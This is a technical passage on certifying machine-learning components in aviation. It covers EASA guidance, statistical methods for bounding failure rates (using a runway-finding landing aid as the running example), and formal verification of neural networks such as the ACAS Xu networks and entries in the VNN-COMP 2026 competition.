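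Later guidance keeps the connection between a model's performance and the safety analysis, at least in general terms. EASA describes proposed Issue 03 as building on Issue 02, and its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities includes "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" in AI assurance. According to Halldale, the regulatory affairs team at the training company CAE reads the 2025 proposal as requiring a risk assessment that covers traditional failure modes and hazards specific to AI. None of these statements commits EASA to the nine steps, which Issue 02 presents only as one possible approach.

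### What the probability means

In a footnote to SA-01-6, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It cites Delseny and colleagues, who present their discussion as the first conclusion of work in progress.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish random errors, which vary when someone repeats a measurement, from systematic errors, which are the same each time. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers both in hardware but only systematic errors in software. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned models are stochastic by nature and also make random errors, so the current software standards do not apply to them. By their own definition, though, if a network always gives the same output for a given image, its mistake on that image is systematic. Their practical conclusion still holds, because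 the crew will get wrong positions at some rate in either case.

The word "probability" also has two meanings in this work. It is how often something happens in repeated trials on the frequentist interpretation, and it can express how strongly the evidence supports a belief on the Bayesian one. Engineers can count failed relays, but a 10⁻⁹ event is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency this way. Analysts therefore combine measured failure rates for components with assumptions about how failures spread through the system, so the result is partly a judgement.

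As far as Delseny and colleagues know, classical safety assessments do not quantify the uncertainty in their results. Analysts compensate by making pessimistic assumptions, considering only foreseeable conditions, analysing the same system by several methods, and revising the analysis after accidents and incidents. Delseny and colleagues consider it most suitable to interpret probabilities as degrees of belief when analysing the safety of learned models, and want every assessment to state which interpretation it uses.

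For the landing aid, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per approach could mean that engineers counted about ten failures in a million representative approaches. It could also mean that they measured the error rate on single images, assumed errors persist with probability 0.9, and calculated the probability per approach. Another team might reasonably assume 0.5 and get a different probability from the same images. An authority that receives the calculated figure has to examine the assumption as closely as the test results.

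EASA also asks applicants, under SA-01-4, to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatory or epistemic. Under SA-01-5, they should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical and allow for the rest conservatively in any quantitative analysis. EASA leaves epistemic uncertainty to the learning-assurance objectives, so the calculated failure probability leaves out much of what the developers don't know. If the training and test data both contain too few images of snow-covered runways, that probability could be much too low for winter flying. The applicant would have to discover this by checking the data.

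### Whether a learned component should have a failure rate

Analysts do not assign failure rates to conventional software, but Durand and colleagues favour breaking with this established practice for neural networks. They compare their method to hardware qualification, in which engineers treat the component as a closed box, derive a permitted failure probability from the safety analysis and test whether the component meets it. Delseny and colleagues likewise argue that if software standards covered random errors, specifications should include an acceptable error rate, as they do for hardware.

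The best reason for doing so is that the developers know the network is sometimes wrong. Programmers can usually repair a mistake they find in ordinary code, so it is at least reasonable to install the program on the assumption that no known dangerous faults remain. Developers who find 200 failures in a million runway images can retrain the network, but the new one will probably fail on other images. Eventually they install a network they know to be imperfect, with an error rate they have already measured.

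A defender of the existing convention can answer that relays wear out at different times in different aircraft, while a network's mistakes, like a programmer's, are in every copy. Every aircraft that lands on the same confusing runway on the same morning may get a wrong position. An analyst who treated the network's failures as independent would repeat the mistake behind the figure of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The network's failure rate also depends on where and when the airline flies. Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too, but engineers can predict them from reliability handbooks, and they have no such handbook for runway images.

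These are good reasons to state the conditions attached to a rate and to be careful when combining it with others. They are weaker reasons for having no rate, because the errors will occur whether or not anyone counts them. A stronger worry is that a developer with impressive test results might ask to follow a less rigorous process. Neither EASA nor Durand and colleagues would allow this. EASA wants an assurance level for the component and, where the safety assessment is quantitative, failure probabilities as well. Durand and colleagues combine their failure probability with a software process suited to the assurance level. A failure rate allows for the errors a network makes even when built as intended, while development assurance guards against developers' mistakes, such as loading the wrong parameters.

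Delseny and colleagues relate the two by comparing the model's own error rate with the risk that is acceptable for the system.

| Model's error rate | What the developers need to do |
|---|---|
| Much higher than the acceptable risk | Add an independent means of filtering out the model's errors; a stricter development process will not solve the problem |
| About the same | Follow the development standards, and keep the model's errors and engineering mistakes together within the acceptable risk |
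| Much lower | Follow the existing standards, because engineering mistakes now contribute more to the risk |

The landing aid with persistent errors belongs in the top row. It gives a wrong position on 1.2% of approaches, and the limit is 0.001%. Developing the same network at level A instead of level C would not change either figure.

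## Checking the bound by testing

The landing aid from the previous section may give the crew a wrong position on at most one approach in 100,000. The simplest evidence that it meets this limit is a long series of test approaches without a wrong position. The required number of approaches depends on the limit and on the confidence level, which is the share of repeated tests in which the procedure would give a correct bound.

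### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A network that fails with probability p or more therefore passes the whole series with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of accepting such a network down to α, the engineers need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

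At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. For small p, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The last column of the table is calculated for 100 airliners, each carrying the aid with its display hidden from the crew and recording five approaches a day.

| Limit on p | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence | Time to record the 95% series |
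|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | About 300,000 | About 461,000 | 20 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion | About 4.6 billion | 16,400 years |

A limit of 10⁻⁵ per approach is therefore within reach of a patient developer, while 10⁻⁹ is not.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If engineers tested many networks whose failure rate was exactly at the limit, about 5% of them would pass. The 95% does not mean that a network that has passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good networks usually are.

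A network is likely to pass the test only if its failure rate is well below the limit. One that fails on five approaches in a million, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 approaches without a failure. At one failure in a million, the chance rises to 74%.

### Tests with some failures

One failure in 300,000 approaches does not prove that the network misses its target. Engineers can still calculate an upper limit p_U from k failures in n trials by solving

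Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true failure probability is p_U. With k = 0 the equation becomes the zero-failure rule. Each failure the plan allows makes the test longer, but it also gives a network close to the limit a better chance.

| Failures allowed | Approaches needed to show p below 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence | Highest failure rate that passes |
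|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 2.1 per million |
| 2 | 630,000 | 3.2 per million |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 4.8 per million |
| 10 | 1.70 million | 5.9 per million |

A similar equation gives a lower limit, and the two limits form an exact binomial interval. If a network fails on 200 of a million independent images, the 95% interval runs from 173 to 230 failures per million images.

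The engineers have to choose the row before testing starts. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 474,000 approaches, they give a bad network a second chance to pass. A network exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

If the network is repaired after a failure, its earlier successes no longer count, because they belong to a different network. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair could make a program less reliable by any amount. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. The developers of a retrained landing aid would therefore have to start testing again from zero, preferably with approaches not used in the retraining.

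### Why testing does not reach 10⁻⁹

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli of NASA, 1993) considers a system that must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years. The paper is about conventional programs, but its model also fits a frozen network because only the inputs are random.

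Developers normally remove each fault they find in testing, and reliability growth models use the times between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program has become. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to 0.08% as its developers removed six faults. According to the model, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

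Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown at much more modest levels of reliability. A command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Total testing time grew from 6,380 units to 74,364 between those points, so nearly twelve times the testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that often cause failures, leaving those that rarely do. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

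Another hope was to combine several moderately reliable programs. If three separately written versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, it fails on about three inputs in 10¹², provided the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can expose such dependence when failures are common, but it cannot rule it out when they are rare. Versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours might fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a joint failure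 rate about 300 times too low.

Neither paper dismisses the target. Littlewood and Strigini consider 10⁻⁹ a reasonable requirement for critical aircraft systems, and think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of the safety analysis is numerical. They object to claiming such a figure without a way to demonstrate it. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, still described the levels one can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

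Modest levels of reliability can still be useful, however. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

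The landing aid's limit of 10⁻⁵ per approach is in what Butler and Finelli call the moderate range, 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Their argument does not rule out testing this limit, but it does apply to a network whose failure would be catastrophic.

### Adding prior evidence

An assessor who has inspected the developers' work, or watched an earlier version in service, already knows something about p. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of p before the test, and then updates it with the results. Few assessors could honestly write down a whole distribution, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one and fills in the rest with the most pessimistic values consistent with that part.

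Say the assessor believes, with probability θ, that p is no higher than some small value ε, and wants to know whether p is below the limit b. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, where a good network is most likely to fail the test. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a bad network is most likely to slip through. After n trials without a failure,

P(p ≤ b) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

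An assessor who starts out 90% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁶ needs about 83,000 approaches without a failure to be 95% sure that p is below 10⁻⁵. That is just over a quarter of the 300,000 the zero-failure rule requires, although the 95% here is a degree of belief about this network, which the rule's 95% is not. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 327,000 approaches without a failure, which is more than the rule requires.

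The method assumes that the prior belief is sound, and the test does little to check it. For conventional software, the belief may be that the program contains no faults, which careful development or a mathematical proof can make plausible. Developers of a runway-finding network usually know that it fails on some images, so they have to justify a small but non-zero ε. The most natural evidence for that is more testing, but they must not use the same tests both to support the prior belief and to update it.

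A single failure also reduces the guaranteed probability of the claim "p is at most 10⁻⁶" to zero, until the assessor supplies some further belief. The claim allows p to be exactly zero, and the most pessimistic prior would now put the whole 90% on that value, which the failure has ruled out.

For a target of 10⁻⁹, even engineers who are 90% sure that the system is perfect would still need to run about 750 million trials. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded, in general terms, that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to solve the problem.

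### Simulating rare failures more often

Computers can simulate approaches far faster than aircraft can fly them. If one processor takes ten seconds per approach, 10,000 processors can simulate three billion in five weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that accelerated testing could work for systems that operate slowly but can be tested quickly, but they did not expect it to help with real-time control. Computing power is now a smaller obstacle than simulator accuracy, because a claim of 10⁻⁹ would require a simulator that is accurate for even the strangest one approach in a billion.

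Engineers can also reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Write f(x) for how often situation x occurs in operation, g(x) for how often the simulator produces it, and F(x) for a function that is 1 if the aid fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = E_f[F(X)] = E_g[F(X) · f(X)/g(X)].

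The subscripts show which frequencies the average uses. Each simulated failure counts with the weight f/g.

For example, one approach in 10,000 might have low sun on a wet runway, and the network might fail on 1% of those. These failures add 10⁻⁶ to the overall probability. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million approaches to produce 100 such failures. If the engineers instead run 20,000 approaches and give half of them low sun and a wet runway, they will also see about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, because the simulation makes these conditions 5,000 times more common, and the estimate is again 10⁻⁶, give or take 20%.

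This method needs fewer runs only if the engineers know which conditions cause most of the failures. The other 10,000 runs cover all remaining conditions, and if none of them fails, the engineers have shown only that the failure probability there is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 times the limit. To claim a lower probability, they have to assume that the network hardly ever fails outside the conditions they singled out. They also need to know how often those conditions occur, because twice as many wet mornings would double the estimate.

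Adaptive versions of the method search for dangerous conditions by steering the simulation towards runs that came close to failing. This works well for an automatic landing, where the aircraft must touch down at least 60 metres past the threshold and a touchdown at 70 metres is a near miss. Digital systems often fail without near misses first. Littlewood and Strigini note that software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. For example, a network may locate the runway to within a pixel in one image and mistake a road for the runway in the next.

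### Generalisation bounds

Research on machine learning offers a different set of formulas for errors on new data. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. Let R(h) be the expected error of a fixed network h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R̂(h) be its average error on n independent examples that played no part in its development. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

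EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project called MLEAP, uses a version that limits the difference in both directions. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for the agency. To keep the difference below 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, they calculate, a developer needs 265 million test examples. (A footnote gives almost 50,000 examples for a difference of 10⁻² at 90% confidence, but the formula yields about 15,000.)

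These numbers overstate how much testing is needed. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance affects the average most, and it is no tighter when failures are rare. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence would take 15 billion approaches without a failure, 50,000 times as many as under the zero-failure rule. The exact binomial calculation is better for outcomes that are either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for averages of a graded score, such as how much of the true runway the network's outline covers.

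Both methods require a network that was fixed before anyone looked at the test data. Bounds based on model complexity avoid this requirement by using the training data. Training picks the network that fits those data best, so its error on them is usually lower than its error on new data, and the bound has to hold for every network that training could have picked. The bound therefore includes an extra term for the variety of possible networks. Classical theory measures this variety by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of the chosen type can label in every possible way. PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", treat the network as drawn at random from a distribution and measure how far training moved that distribution from one chosen beforehand.

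One of the PAC-Bayes bounds that the MLEAP project selected, by McAllester, adds this margin to the average training error:

√( (KL + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) ).

N is the number of training examples, and KL is the distance between the two distributions. Here is what a million examples give at 95% confidence:

| Method | Margin above the measured error |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial on held-out data, no failures | 0.0003% |
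| Hoeffding on held-out data | 0.12% |
| McAllester on training data, KL = 0 | 0.48% |
| McAllester on training data, KL = 10,000 | 7.1% |

Even in the third row, where training has changed nothing, the margin is hundreds of times larger than 10⁻⁵. The KL values are only illustrative, but a network that has learned a difficult task will have moved some distance from its starting point.

MLEAP tested its selected bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft skins, and replacing the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones. In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation,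 so minimising them could make a network generalise worse. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) also calls current bounds loose and of limited use for evaluating a model in a given operational design domain. These findings, and Delseny and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁵ training samples for one classical bound, suggest that complexity bounds may help developers compare designs but will not establish a certification figure for a deep network.

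Held-out data lose their value if developers use them to choose between networks. In a note to their second report on neural networks, Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees may no longer hold. If 1,000 candidate networks all fail on one approach in 50,000, twice the permitted rate, each has a 0.25% chance of completing 300,000 approaches without a failure. If their failures are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes, and a developer who picks that one will wrongly believe it meets the limit. The usual correction is to divide α by the number of candidates, which requires developers to keep an honest count. For 1,000 candidates, this raises the requirement to about 990,000 approaches, a modest increase for that many attempts.

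### Models that answer differently on each run

So far, each trial has used one new input. A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same input, so testers must decide how many inputs to use and how many times to run each. For example, if a model reads back a controller's clearance, a run counts as a failure when the model gets the runway, heading or altitude wrong.

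Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on clearance x, and μ the average of q over all clearances. Two kinds of variation affect an estimate of μ:

- σ_B² = Var[q(X)] is the variation between inputs, because some clearances are harder than others;
- σ_W² = E[q(X)(1 − q(X))] is the variation between runs on the same input.

If the testers draw m clearances at random and run each k times independently, the variance of their estimate is

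Var(μ̂) = σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mk).

More runs reduce only the second term. Two imaginary models with the same average failure rate show how much this matters. One fails every time on 1% of clearances and never on the rest, while the other fails 1% of the time on every clearance.

| | Always fails on 1% of inputs | Fails 1% of the time on every input |
|---|---|---|
| σ_B² | 0.0099 | 0 |
| σ_W² | 0 | 0.0099 |
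| Standard error, 1,000 inputs run 10 times each | 0.31 points | 0.10 points |
| Standard error, 10,000 inputs run once each | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| Failure rate of a majority of three runs | 1% | 0.03% |

For a fixed number of runs, testers get the best estimate by using a new input every time. Repeating inputs makes sense when new ones take a lot of work to prepare, for instance because a controller has to write and check each one. If preparing a new input takes c times as much work as another run, the number of runs per input that gives the best estimate for a given amount of work is √(c σ_W²/σ_B²), where σ_W² is the variance between runs on the same input and σ_B² is the variance between the mean results for different inputs. With c = 100 and equal variances, it is ten.

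The zero-failure rule needs the same care when tests repeat inputs. If the model's failures are tied to particular inputs, running 300 clearances ten times each without a failure counts as 300 trials, not 3,000. It shows only that the failure rate is below 1%, rather than below 0.1%.

The last row of the table comes from the formula Butler and Finelli used for three programs. If each run fails with probability q, independently of the others, at least two of three fail with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is 0.000298 for q = 0.01. Voting doesn't help the model that always fails on the same clearances, because all three runs get them wrong. On a clearance where q is above one half, voting increases the probability of failure, for example from 60% to 65%. Voting also requires a way to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

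Running each clearance once cannot distinguish the two models, since each would fail on about 100 of 10,000. Rerunning each model's failed clearances takes only about 100 more runs and shows the difference. One model will fail on all of them again, and the other on about one.

Measurements on real models often cover variation between runs or variation between inputs, but not both. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment of September 2025, eight of the 1,000 runs took the less common wording where the texts first diverged. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for the probability of that wording is 0.35% to 1.6%, though runs that share a server and its batches may not be independent. The experiment measured variation between runs very well, but it could not measure variation between inputs because it used only one input (m = 1). The divergence was not a failure, since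 both wordings were correct. Measuring a failure rate requires first defining the acceptable answers and then counting the runs that fall outside them.

### Whether the test data represent operation

Every calculation above gives a failure rate for the population from which the trials came. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must statistically resemble operational inputs for any prediction to hold, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so engineers could not convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

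The condition becomes stricter as the target becomes lower. Suppose the tests show a failure probability of at most b, but leave out a share w of the situations that occur in operation. Since the network might fail in all of those, the most the engineers can say is

p ≤ (1 − w)b + w.

If the test data omit conditions found in one approach in 1,000, such as flooded fields, a test result of 10⁻⁵ supports a claim of only about 10⁻³. To support a claim near 10⁻⁵, the omitted conditions must occur in no more than about one approach in 100,000. Showing that from experience takes another 300,000 approaches, all under conditions the test data cover.

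Independence can also fail without anyone noticing. The 100 airliners that record 300,000 approaches might use only 300 runways. If the network's errors depend mainly on the runway, approaches to the same runway resemble repeated runs on one input, and the fleet has supplied only 300 independent trials. A perfect record would then show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of runways cause persistent trouble. The developer could avoid generalising to other runways by restricting the operational design domain to those 300. The aid would then be useful to fewer airlines, and the figures would still hold only if the runways' paint, lights and surroundings stayed the same.

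Engineers would like to measure representativeness directly. In Issue 02, EASA listed the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges, and expected MLEAP's results to help complete its methods of compliance. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties and tested a range of tools. None isolated even some of the factors, and all left much to expert judgement. Part of the difficulty is fundamental, because measuring how well a dataset represents the world requires knowing the full range of what happens there and how often.

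Training and searching for faults benefit from many examples of rare conditions, but measuring a failure rate requires conditions in the proportions found in operation. The network in the earlier snow example is wrong on 0.01% of images when 2% of them show snow. If half of the test images show snow, the raw error rate is 0.2%, and the developers have to weight the error rates for images with and without snow by each group's share of operation to get back to 0.01%. They have to get the 2% figure from weather records and flight schedules, because the proportion of snow in the test images differs from that in operation.

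## Proving bounds for every input in a region

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within a stated bound for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Because the proof does not rely on sampling, the result needs no statistical confidence level and does not depend on how often each input occurs.

Let R be the set of inputs and A the set of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is that h(x) is in A for every x in R, which is the envelope property restricted to a region. EASA's stability requirement (inputs closer than δ give outputs closer than ε) is a similar claim, and engineers usually prove it around one stored image x₀ at a time. R then contains every image in which each pixel is within δ of the same pixel in x₀, and A contains every output within ε of f(x₀).

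Even a partial proof can shorten testing. Suppose the proof covers every input in R, operational inputs fall outside R with probability w, and tests show that the failure probability outside R is at most b. The overall failure probability is then at most w × b. With w = 1% and b = 10⁻³, this bound equals the landing aid's limit of 10⁻⁵. Establishing this value of b takes about 3,000 failure-free trials instead of 300,000, but every trial must use an input from outside R, and the engineers also need evidence for w.

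### Interval propagation

The simplest method replaces the value of every input and neuron with an interval. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A program finds the smallest possible sum by using the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. It uses the opposite limits to find the largest sum. If the sum lies between l and u, the ReLU's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the program continues to the next layer.

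Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with two hidden neurons to illustrate a more exact method. Their equations for it amount to

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b,

so y is the absolute value of x. Interval propagation gives these results:

| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Computed range of y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
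| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The bounds in the first row prove that changing the input from 0.5 by up to 0.1 changes the output by no more than 0.1. In the second row, the computed range is correct but too wide, because the method adds the largest a, at x = 1, to the largest b, at x = −1, although the two can't occur together. An engineer couldn't use this range to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, even though that is true. Splitting the input range at zero, as in the last two rows, gives the exact output range.

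In a deep network, the excess width grows from layer to layer, and the final interval may be too wide to be useful. Stronger tools therefore bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of constants, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose.

### Exact methods

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. For a fixed choice of which neurons have positive sums, the network is a linear formula. A program can then use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to look for an input in R whose output lies outside A. If it finds one, engineers can replay it as a counterexample. If no combination of positive and negative neurons allows such an input, the property holds.

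Proving a bound can take a long time because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting neurons into their two cases, positive and negative, for as long as possible. It looks for a solution while letting some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the intervals, which often shows that a neuron can only be in one of the two cases. In experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled all the rest. On eight simple properties with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver finished three, while Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest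 in 93 seconds.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The team's main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern that certified avionics might not have enough memory. They trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for the table, and together these need less than three megabytes.

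Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

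Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the simulated cases. They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
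| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| The advice is "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| The advice is never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Not given |
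| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

They also proved the other three properties, on one network each.

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The property was too strict, but engineers can also prove a property that is too weak to exclude dangerous behaviour. None of the ten properties requires the networks to give the same advice as the lookup table everywhere.

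Engineers can still use a partly verified network if they keep the table entries for inputs where verification fails. They could divide the input space into boxes and try to prove, for each box, that the network never gives advice the table would rule out. In operation, ordinary software would use the network in the proved boxes and the stored table entries in the others. If the proof failed for 5% of a two-gigabyte table, the system would need to store about 100 megabytes of entries. However, the failed boxes would probably lie near the boundaries between advisories, where the choice of advice is most delicate. The designers would also have to check that the advice doesn't switch rapidly back and forth when an aircraft moves between boxes that use the network and boxes that use the table.

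Verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, each within a limit of 116 seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### Network sizes and solving rates in 2026

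Thirteen tools took part in the competition. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Tasks settled by the winner |
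|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on a network's operations and how much the input can change, as well as on the network's size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but it uses simpler operations, and in some of its tasks only a single pixel can change. The percentages also depend on how the organisers and participants chose the tasks. For the 100-class image classifiers, they left out properties that a basic method could prove, so a developer with an ordinary set of properties might do better than 80%.

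Durand and colleagues chose in 2023 to test their runway detector statistically, partly because they considered formal verifiers slow and limited to small, simple networks. Results from the competition have made part of that judgement out of date, at least for networks with millions of parameters. The competition's networks are still far smaller than large language models. Even the small Qwen3-8B has about 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

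Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, which did so once, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. The tasks' proposers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose unsound tools.

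In the longer term, the organisers want tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This would suit certification, because a small checker would be easier to qualify than a large tool running on graphics processors. It would also matter less how developers wrote the large tool. Vibecheck, which came second without an incorrect answer, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

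### Properties of images and sentences

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write down a region such as "intruder directly ahead". They have no such description of the images that contain a runway. Vidot and colleagues describe formal methods as a way to verify well-defined properties, with robustness as their example.

The usual substitute is a very small region around an image with a known label. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another set of tasks simulated indoor camera movements, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. An approaching aircraft moves about seven metres between images, which is 700,000 times as far as the simulated camera shifts.

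The region also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside every region the engineers have checked. They can report the share of test images for which a proof succeeds, but this is again a sample statistic. One classifier in Ladner and colleagues' paper was right on 83.54% of 10,000 test images. For 66.04% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 would make the answer wrong. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was right on only 57.19% and provably right on 35.49%. Developers who want proofs for larger regions may therefore have to accept more errors on ordinary images. Retraining can also change the provable share, as Le and Cao found with their digit classifiers.

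Durand and colleagues point out that changing pixels independently can represent sensor noise but misses changes in brightness, colour saturation or scale. Engineers can handle a uniform change in brightness by adding one number b to every pixel and treating b as an extra input. A proof for b between −30 and 30 then covers large changes to the image. Fog and rain are much harder to describe this way.

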